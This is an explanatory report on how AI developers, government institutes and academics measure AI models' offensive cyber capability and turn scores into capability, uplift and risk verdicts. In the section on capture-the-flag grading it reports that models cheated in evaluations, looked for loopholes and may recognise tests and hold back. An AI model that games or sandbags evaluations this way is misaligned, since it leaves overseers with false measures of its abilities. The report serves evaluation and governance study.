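# How far developers, government institutes and academics agree on the cyber capability of AI models

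## What cyber evaluations measure and who runs them

A cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The model may have to find a weakness in a program, turn a known weakness into a working attack, or move through a network after breaking in. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes, private testing companies and academic researchers run their own. Each evaluator then draws a conclusion, or verdict, from its results.

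These verdicts sometimes appear to differ. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a typical example, summarizes three outside assessments of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its short cyber tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tests, but CAISI's experts, probing the model by hand, observed only a marginal increase over the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular, a private security lab, found that the model gives significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled attackers, where uplift means how much better an attacker does with the model than with existing tools. Whether these findings conflict depends on what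 each group tested, which version of the model it used, and how it defined its terms.

### The evaluators and their access

Developers have the widest access. They can test any checkpoint of a model (a version saved at a particular point in training), with safeguards on or off and with as much computing power as they choose to use. They also write the system card, so readers often first see outside evaluators' findings in the developer's summary.

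Outside testers' results can depend heavily on which checkpoint they receive. AISI tested one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one under the same name. The newer checkpoint produced stronger cyber results, including the first completion of both of the institute's simulated networks.

AISI and CAISI are government bodies that test models by agreement with the companies. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partnerships and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whose results the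 public may never see. AISI and CAISI sometimes test models together. AISI lists joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Both institutes often get a reduced-refusal version of a model, which declines fewer requests than the released model and is not available to ordinary customers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave each of them a representative launch checkpoint and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals for cyber work. Without such a version, an evaluator may count a refusal as a failure even when the model could have done the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found that refusals and faulty tool use were among the problems that spoiled runs.

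Irregular works under contract with developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use its tests. It keeps the tests private, which makes the answers less likely to leak into a model's training data but also prevents anyone else from rerunning the tests. A tester does not need the developer's help with an open-weight model, because anyone may download the model's files. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

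Academics usually have access only to the public model, with its refusals and the developer's usage limits in place. Many researchers therefore rely on the developer's own numbers for closed models. For example, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on training models for cyber work, tested the open models in one common set-up but copied the closed models' scores from their developers. When a table combines scores from both sources, a gap between an open and a closed model may come partly from differences in set-up.

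### The kinds of task

In the simplest evaluations, a model answers hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. One question might show four fragments of code and ask which of them lets an attacker slip commands into a database. Question sets are quick and cheap to run, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* places them at the beginning of the field, before anyone asked models to carry out attacks. They test knowledge, but *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combined knowledge questions with practical exercises in a collection of over 10,000 items, found that a model's security knowledge did not imply an ability to attack or defend.

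In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a format from hacking competitions, the model must recover a hidden string of characters called the flag. In a cryptography task, the model may receive the flag encrypted and have to find the mistake in the encryption. In a web task, the flag is on a machine with vulnerable software, and the model must break in over the network to read it. Difficulty varies widely, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* uses levels that run from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. OpenAI now reports only professional-level CTFs, which require chaining at least two steps of exploitation and cannot be solved by following a textbook example.

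The flag makes grading easy, but it shows only that the model obtained the string. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn that models look for loopholes, and add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Exploiting a loophole inflates a model's score, while a model that recognises a test and holds back will look weaker than it is.

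CTF authors usually build the flaw into the task, whereas vulnerability reproduction uses flaws that real programs once had. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 such cases from 188 software projects. The agent receives the unrepaired source code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to its agent. The agent could submit trial inputs repeatedly and see each time whether the program had crashed in the relevant way. It then had to choose one file as its final answer, and only that file counted.

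The difficulty of an evaluation depends largely on the information given to the agent. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that an agent given only the code faces a zero-day scenario, in which nobody has yet described or repaired the flaw. The task is then vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software. Providing a description of the flaw or a copy of the repair makes the task easier, so the same benchmark can pose different problems. CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, has an easier and a harder version. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the harder one, giving the model no description of the flaw and no source code.

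Exploit development means turning a crash into an attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this on 898 cases from popular software. It gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw, which is what an agent in *CyberGym* has to produce. If a malformed image crashes a picture viewer, for example, the exploit developer has to change the image so that the viewer runs the attacker's commands, and has to get past the defences that modern systems have against this. A model that is good at reproducing flaws may not be good at exploiting them. When OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search well-defended software for days, the model found credible flaws, but it was weak at deciding which deserved more work and at turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

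Most of these tasks test one skill or a short chain of skills. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must link many steps to reach a goal. AISI built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also uses multi-stage attacks. A model's results on single tasks can differ sharply from its results on long ones. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model diagnosed a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and recovered the protected text, but solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios.

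Ranges are easier targets than many real networks. Those that AISI used for Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Failures on a range can also be hard to interpret. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence about industrial systems. Researchers have begun to add defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), models had to adapt their attacks to protections on the target machines. *AgentCyberRange* still leaves out much of a real attack, since it covers only breaking into web applications and what an attacker does once inside.

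In tests on old flaws, a model may also remember the published solution. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the model current software with no planted flaw. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the agent faces a real system, such as a phone or a database, with a fixed goal and starting point but no hint about the route. One challenge starts inside a phone app that has no special permissions, and the agent must extract a file from the Downloads folder. Nobody knows beforehand how hard such a challenge is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and corrects the estimate after seeing what models managed. Results also go out of date as vendors repair their products, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Free-ranging bug hunting has no such controls. It can yield discoveries of obvious practical importance, but they depend on the choice of target,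 the operator's tools and luck, so it is hard to compare models.

### From attempts to scores

A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs an agent scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For CTFs, OpenAI uses a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a program that carries out the model's commands. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most audits of leading models make too little allowance for how much an attacker could improve the agent. An attacker with money at stake and a reliable way to check whether an attack worked can keep improving it long after an evaluator has stopped.

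Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and produce in one attempt at a task (a token is a fragment of a word). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, argues for large budgets for this reason.

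Models do not behave the same way on every attempt, so evaluators repeat each task and often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time and that the attempts are independent. It fails five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, and so

pass@5 = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

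Over twelve attempts the figure is 93%. The same model on the same task could appear in three documents as 20%, 67% and 93%.

This conversion works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. If a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 20%. Actual results tend to fall between no gain from extra attempts and the gain the conversion predicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 66.7% on AISI's expert-level tasks. If the model had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would have been above 99%. AISI measured 90.5%, presumably because a few tasks were much harder for the model than the others.

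Estimating pass@k from a small number of runs takes some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) sets out the usual method. If c of n runs succeeded, one computes the chance that k runs, drawn from the n without replacement, would all be failures, and subtracts it from 1:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because the formula's curve flattens as the success rate rises, and a chance overestimate of the rate therefore adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away.

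The choice of k also reflects an assumption about the attacker. OpenAI reports pass@12 for its CTFs and counts a cyber range scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. It uses pass@1 for CVE-Bench, reasoning that consistency affects an attacker's costs and the chance of evading defences that look for many attempts. A high k suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while pass@1 is probably more realistic for a closely watched target.

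### What it means for evaluators to agree

The strictest kind of agreement is the same score, which can be expected only if evaluators ran the same evaluation in the same way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into elements that include the task, the model version, the means of access, the tools, the budget, the metric and the baseline (the reference point for comparison). A change in any of these can change the score. In its report on a joint exercise by several countries' institutes, AISI noted that small changes in method had produced large effects in earlier rounds.

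Evaluators can also agree on the ranking of models while their scores differ. If one scores model A at 60% and model B at 45%, and another scores them at 30% and 20%, both rank A higher. A smaller budget or a less effective scaffold may lower every score without changing the order. But rankings can change with the metric, even within one institute's results. OpenAI notes that on AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 came first by pass@5 and second by pass@1.

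Evaluators can also agree on the verdict, which matters most for decisions about release. Even with quite different scores, they may place a model on the same side of a threshold. A threshold is a capability level in a developer's safety framework that triggers stronger safeguards. Similar scores can also lead to opposite verdicts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a dispute in which both sides could accept the same benchmark scores and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was on a par with it across a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch.

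## The difference between capability, uplift and risk in cyber verdicts

Anthropic and the sceptics of Mythos Preview could accept the same benchmark scores and still disagree, because the scores are evidence only of absolute capability, which is what a model can do in a test, regardless of what other tools can do. Uplift is how much better attackers do with the model than the same attackers would do without it. Operational risk is the harm to expect in the real world, which depends on the attackers, the defences, who has access to the model and what safeguards it has.

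### What evidence each question needs

A test score and a description of the test are enough for a verdict on absolute capability. If a model takes over a simulated network, it can do so under those conditions, regardless of how human hackers would perform. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

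Uplift requires a comparison. In its simplest form it is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

Both rates must refer to the same kind of attacker, with the same target and the same amount of time. Suppose a model raises novices' success from 5% to 40% and experts' from 85% to 90%. The uplift is 35 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts, so a claim about uplift means little without specifying the kind of attacker. The difference in success rates may also not reflect a gain in speed, since an expert who would have succeeded anyway may now need an hour instead of a week.

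Uplift also depends on which tools the attacker has without the model. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not achieve it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A recent model may offer a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021, yet add little for an attacker who can already download a nearly equal model.

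Most of the evidence about operational risk comes from outside the capability test. An evaluator needs to know how many attackers would want to use the model, how well their likely targets defend themselves, and whether the model's safeguards would stop the attackers. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, which changes over the model's life. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and measures against large-scale misuse after release.

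### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI has two formal cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, which are systems with fair protection against attack, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools but without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

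OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyber mainly concern absolute capability, and an evaluator could establish that a model is Critical without studying human attackers. High involves some comparison, since the evaluator has to know the existing bottlenecks, but its wording doesn't specify an attacker or a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more explicit, as it concerns how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

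The cyber wording also leaves much to judgement. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model reaches High, because only one of them considers the targets reasonably hardened.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts cyber capability into three tiers. The lowest ranges from help no better than public resources to material assistance with known methods of attack. Tier 2 uses the same language as High but describes the result as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so the test includes uplift and specifies the type of attacker. Tier 3 matches Critical almost word for word.

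The two documents also define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that cost $5 billion would therefore meet the Frontier Governance Framework's definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

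OpenAI attaches duties to both its High and Critical thresholds. Before it releases a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For cyber, it also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model during large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. A tester's statement that a model is the strongest so far does not trigger any of these duties.

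OpenAI may also apply a threshold before it has shown that a model meets it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. Within a month, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold. The August statement expressed uncertainty, so an outside tester who found no Critical capability then would not have contradicted it.

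High and Critical have these meanings only within OpenAI's policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, identifies features that developers' policies share, such as conditions for halting development, but notes that each policy takes its own approach to risk. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. These similarities in structure do not make a level in one policy equivalent to a level in another.

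OpenAI's own wording may also change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, saying it now needed a broader approach to monitoring, alignment and security.

### From test results to the cost of an attack

Evaluators can judge whether a model removes a bottleneck only if they know where the bottlenecks are. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a way to find them. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of them. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, for example, can take an expert months, which has helped limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

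The researchers first identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, by analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and records of past incidents. They then divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions inside the network. To find the costly stages, they used detailed reconstructions of real breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs in historical cases. They selected tests aimed at those stages. The results are meant to contribute to a "cost differential score", which estimates how far a model could lower the cost of attacks.

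Two models with the same score on a benchmark that weights every skill equally could save an attacker very different amounts of time, depending on whether they speed up the bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 70 on developing the exploit and 10 on reconnaissance. A model that halves the reconnaissance time saves 5 hours, while one that halves the exploit development time saves 35.

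Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 private challenges and allowing 30 commands for each. The model solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium tasks and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge belongs to only one of these groups, the only counts that fit are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success at exploitation would have doubled that rate, so the ranking of skills is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

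The researchers concluded that the model could not "enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors". This is a judgement about uplift, and they did not present it as a formal threshold decision. It goes some way beyond the measurements. The framework recommends comparing a model's completion time with that of a human or of other tools, but the reported results are success rates, which alone do not show how many hours an attacker would save. The limit of 30 commands may also have hidden some of the model's capability.

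Even accurate estimates of the savings at each stage might not predict the effect on a whole attack. A group gains little from cheaper exploits if it cannot get its malware past the victim's defences. The choice of typical attacks can also mislead because it is based on past attacks, and AI could make worthwhile an attack that is now too expensive for anyone to attempt. The researchers intend to keep updating the collection, but evidence of a new kind of attack may arrive only after someone has used it.

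### From test results to a claim of inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the conclusion a developer wants to defend and works back to the tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. The paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute now called AISI, uses the simplest kind of argument for AI. This is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause unacceptable cyber harm even if it had no safeguards.

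The template divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones, and the developer draws up risk models for the familiar kinds. Each risk model combines an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert with help from an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker.

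The developer focuses on the risk models that demand the least skill. The reasoning is that a system that cannot help with the easiest harmful attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The developer then picks proxy tasks, such as CTFs on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and explains why they stand in for the real activity. It tests the system on these tasks through automated runs, runs with human oversight or trials with human participants. Results below the apprentice's level support the claim of inability for that risk model.

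This procedure does not work for new kinds of attack, because it is impossible to write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, with a plan for revising the safety case and responding to the findings.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and Goemans and colleagues call the challenges that could break it "defeaters". The list of risk models may omit an important one. The proxy tasks may be unlike real attacks, or refusals and a small budget may have lowered the score. The least skilled attack may also not always be the first that a model can assist. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at avoiding detection than at reconnaissance, and a model with an uneven profile could fail the easiest complete attack but give an experienced group the one skill the group lacks. Finally, several risks that are acceptable one by one may be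 unacceptable together.

Success on the tests shows less than failure does. If the model performs above the apprentice's level, the developer can no longer cite the tests as evidence that the model is unable to cause serious harm, but the result does not prove that such harm will follow. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm. OpenAI similarly says that some of its automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has.

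### One result and three verdicts

Suppose a model takes over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. An evaluator could fairly call the model very capable, since it completed a long chain of steps without human help.

Now suppose that researchers give the same network to experienced penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, and that nine in ten take it over within a day with or without the model. The model gives these experts little uplift, at least in their success rate. But novices who could not have got in without the model might succeed three times in ten by starting the agent and letting it run, so the verdict on uplift depends on who is using the model.

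The risk also depends on facts the simulation left out. On a defended network, for example, each of the attack's 32 steps might have a 5% chance of alerting staff who then stop it. If those chances are independent, the attack has a 0.95^32, or about 19%, chance of escaping notice. Multiplying this by the original 30% success rate gives about a 6% chance of taking over the network. That is low for any one network, but someone who attacked a thousand such networks could expect to take over nearly 60.

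Whether anyone can make those thousand attempts depends largely on who has access to the model. The developer might offer it only to vetted security companies and monitor what they do with it. If the vetting works and outsiders cannot steal the model or get around its safeguards, the risk may be acceptable. If the developer published the model's files instead, the same test result would suggest a much higher risk. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because others can copy and redistribute it.

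The result would not meet the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns whole operations, because an undefended network is hardly a reasonably hardened target. It would still be strong evidence against a claim that the model cannot help novices.

### Choosing the mildest verdict

One objection to separating the questions is that a developer can then choose which answer to emphasize. In the example above, a company could truthfully advertise "little uplift for experts". It could also compare the model with the latest rival instead of with older tools, or talk mainly about its safeguards.

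A single overall verdict would still depend on these choices but make them harder to see. If the questions are kept separate, a reader can notice that a company has reported on experts and left out novices. The company can also commit in advance to the question that triggers safeguards. OpenAI does this for its High and Critical capability levels by committing to base the rating on a version of the model with reduced refusals and the best available scaffolds.

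OpenAI has since published a severe capability verdict alongside a mild risk verdict. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber functions. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company released another Critical model in November to a small group of vetted customers. In such cases, a reader can accept the capability rating and still doubt that the safeguards are sufficient.

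The objection is stronger against the risk verdict. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argued that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little. Its author was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber.

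A clause on marginal risk also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. There is a case for this rule, because restricting one model prevents less harm when attackers can obtain an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But it means weaker safeguards can count as sufficient even though the model's capability has not changed. An outside tester with a suitable version of the model can check its capability rating, but to check the risk verdict the tester would also need information about users and safeguards, which is held largely by the developer.

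## Developers' evaluations in system cards

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it already treated two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, as High in cybersecurity. The question was whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, the level at which a model can break into well-defended systems in new ways without human help. Three of OpenAI's four in-house tests (CTFs, CVE-Bench and a set of cyber ranges) could provide little evidence about Critical, so OpenAI based its decision mainly on the fourth, VulnLMP, a search for flaws in real software.

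### GPT-5.5 and the case against Critical

OpenAI took its CTFs from public challenges, and an in-house expert judged how much skill each required. The model had 16 attempts at each professional-level challenge. GPT-5.5 did so well that OpenAI considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. OpenAI therefore didn't run it on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power. Models at either the High or the Critical capability level could do this well on the test. Some solutions may also have been in the training data, since the challenges were public.

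CVE-Bench also mainly measures how consistently a model carries out easy attacks, since OpenAI's experts considered its vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether a model can carry out harder attacks. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble moving the other six to its own systems, and ran each task three times. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models.

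GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 15 cyber range scenarios (53.33%), GPT-5.3-Codex 12 (80%), GPT-5.4 11 (73.33%) and GPT-5.5 14 (93.33%). GPT-5.5's gain of 20 percentage points over GPT-5.4 therefore comes from three scenarios. In one, the agent has to discover the network's detection rules and work around them, and it is temporarily locked out if it sets off too many alarms at once. GPT-5.5 failed only the scenario that required it to forge a trusted certificate and divert network traffic to steal a key.

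A single success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, which makes the results sensitive to luck. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16), so two equally capable models could easily get different results. This may be why GPT-5.4 failed a firewall-evasion scenario that its predecessor had passed.

OpenAI attributed the higher pass rate to the model's persistence. It then argued that GPT-5.5 could not carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, because the model had shown limited ability elsewhere to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. This inference is questionable, because an intruder can attack in a new way using stolen passwords and badly configured servers, without any new software flaw. Failure to produce zero-day exploits is good evidence about the Critical threshold's criterion for such exploits, but weaker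 evidence about its criterion for new strategies.

OpenAI's VulnLMP evaluation directly tested whether GPT-5.5 could develop zero-day exploits. The model received the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and tools for pursuing many lines of investigation at once. It had to choose which part of a program to attack, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a promising bug into an attack. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. It counted a result as stronger evidence only if others could reproduce it and a checking system outside the model's control confirmed the effect.

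The credible flaws the model found were memory-handling errors in programs. In some of the best runs it gained partial control, for example by altering data that should have been inaccessible, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI took the partial successes as evidence for a High rating and the lack of a complete exploit as evidence against a Critical one.

That reading fits the wording of the threshold, provided OpenAI tried hard enough to get a complete exploit. Readers can't judge this well because the company did not disclose how many programs it tested or how much computing power it used. The failure is more convincing because the model fell short even though people supervised and redirected the campaigns.

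### Claude Mythos Preview and the Firefox test

Sixteen days before OpenAI published its card, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had saturated nearly all of the company's capture-the-flag (CTF) style tests. The model solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from the public benchmark Cybench, in every attempt. Anthropic was considering whether to stop reporting CTF results, and gave more weight to the model's work on real software.

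Anthropic built its main exploit test from flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the test, a model receives 50 categories of crashes and makes five attempts at an exploit from each, or 250 in all. It has to copy a secret to another directory, which it can do only by running code that the browser's JavaScript engine would normally forbid. Each attempt scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full code execution.

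Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but almost all of its successful attempts used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. The 250 attempts are therefore good evidence that the model can pick out and exploit the most useful flaws, but they provide little evidence of how well it can exploit the rest.

Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two flaws. Mythos Preview still came first. Anthropic concluded that it could use four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in this variant than in the original. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two best flaws in the original test but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were removed.

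The target also lacked the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack, and other layers of defence, so a model that passed would still need further exploits to take over an ordinary user's computer. Mythos Preview succeeded with known crashes in this weakened target. In VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 had to find flaws itself in programs with their standard defences, and it failed to build a complete attack from them. The two results therefore don't show which model was better at exploit development.

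Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, which would also help attackers if the model were widely available. The company offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Because Anthropic trusted these partners, it monitored their use for misuse but did not automatically block any requests.

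Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require this decision. Its formal conclusions under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at a formal cyber level and released it with safeguards. The two companies made different decisions about access, but these were not opposite verdicts on a shared scale.

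### GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical model

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced most of the tests it used for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the CTFs and CVE-Bench were saturated, and that public benchmarks, new internal tests and expert-supervised work had replaced VulnLMP. VulnLMP had provided the strongest evidence against rating GPT-5.5 Critical, but OpenAI published no result on it for Astra, so readers cannot compare the two models on that test. The card mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5.

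One of the new benchmarks, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the AI agent receives the source code, the fix and a description of the flaw. It earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running its own code. If it demonstrates 8 of them over five attempts, it scores 50% for that flaw, but if it runs its own code in any attempt, it scores 100%.

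Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then assembled 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's training cutoff. On this set, Astra still ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities. OpenAI obtained these results with the access it gives to approved defenders, not with the ordinary public version.

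Other results were less one-sided. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in its own systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A model can therefore meet the Critical threshold and still fail most tasks on a hard exploit benchmark.

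The expert-led tests most closely matched the wording of Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core of the system), common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to build a kernel exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

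These tests provide much stronger evidence for Critical than a high benchmark score, because the model had to find new flaws and exploit them without guidance. They don't settle whether it meets the full definition, which requires exploits in many hardened systems, because the expert-led tests covered one browser and one kernel. The other tests found zero-days in more targets, but not all of these were hardened. Irregular, whose findings OpenAI included in the card, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets.

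OpenAI did not specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", a weaker condition than the threshold's "without human intervention". The expert-led tests came close to the stricter condition, but someone who read only the summary could not tell that.

OpenAI's accounts of the kernel attack also differ, without explanation. On 1 September the company wrote that Astra had combined multiple vulnerabilities into one attack. Two days later, in the system card, it wrote that the model had used one vulnerability to finish the exploit. Both accounts may be true if the other vulnerabilities helped with earlier steps. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI withheld the details to protect systems that might still be vulnerable.

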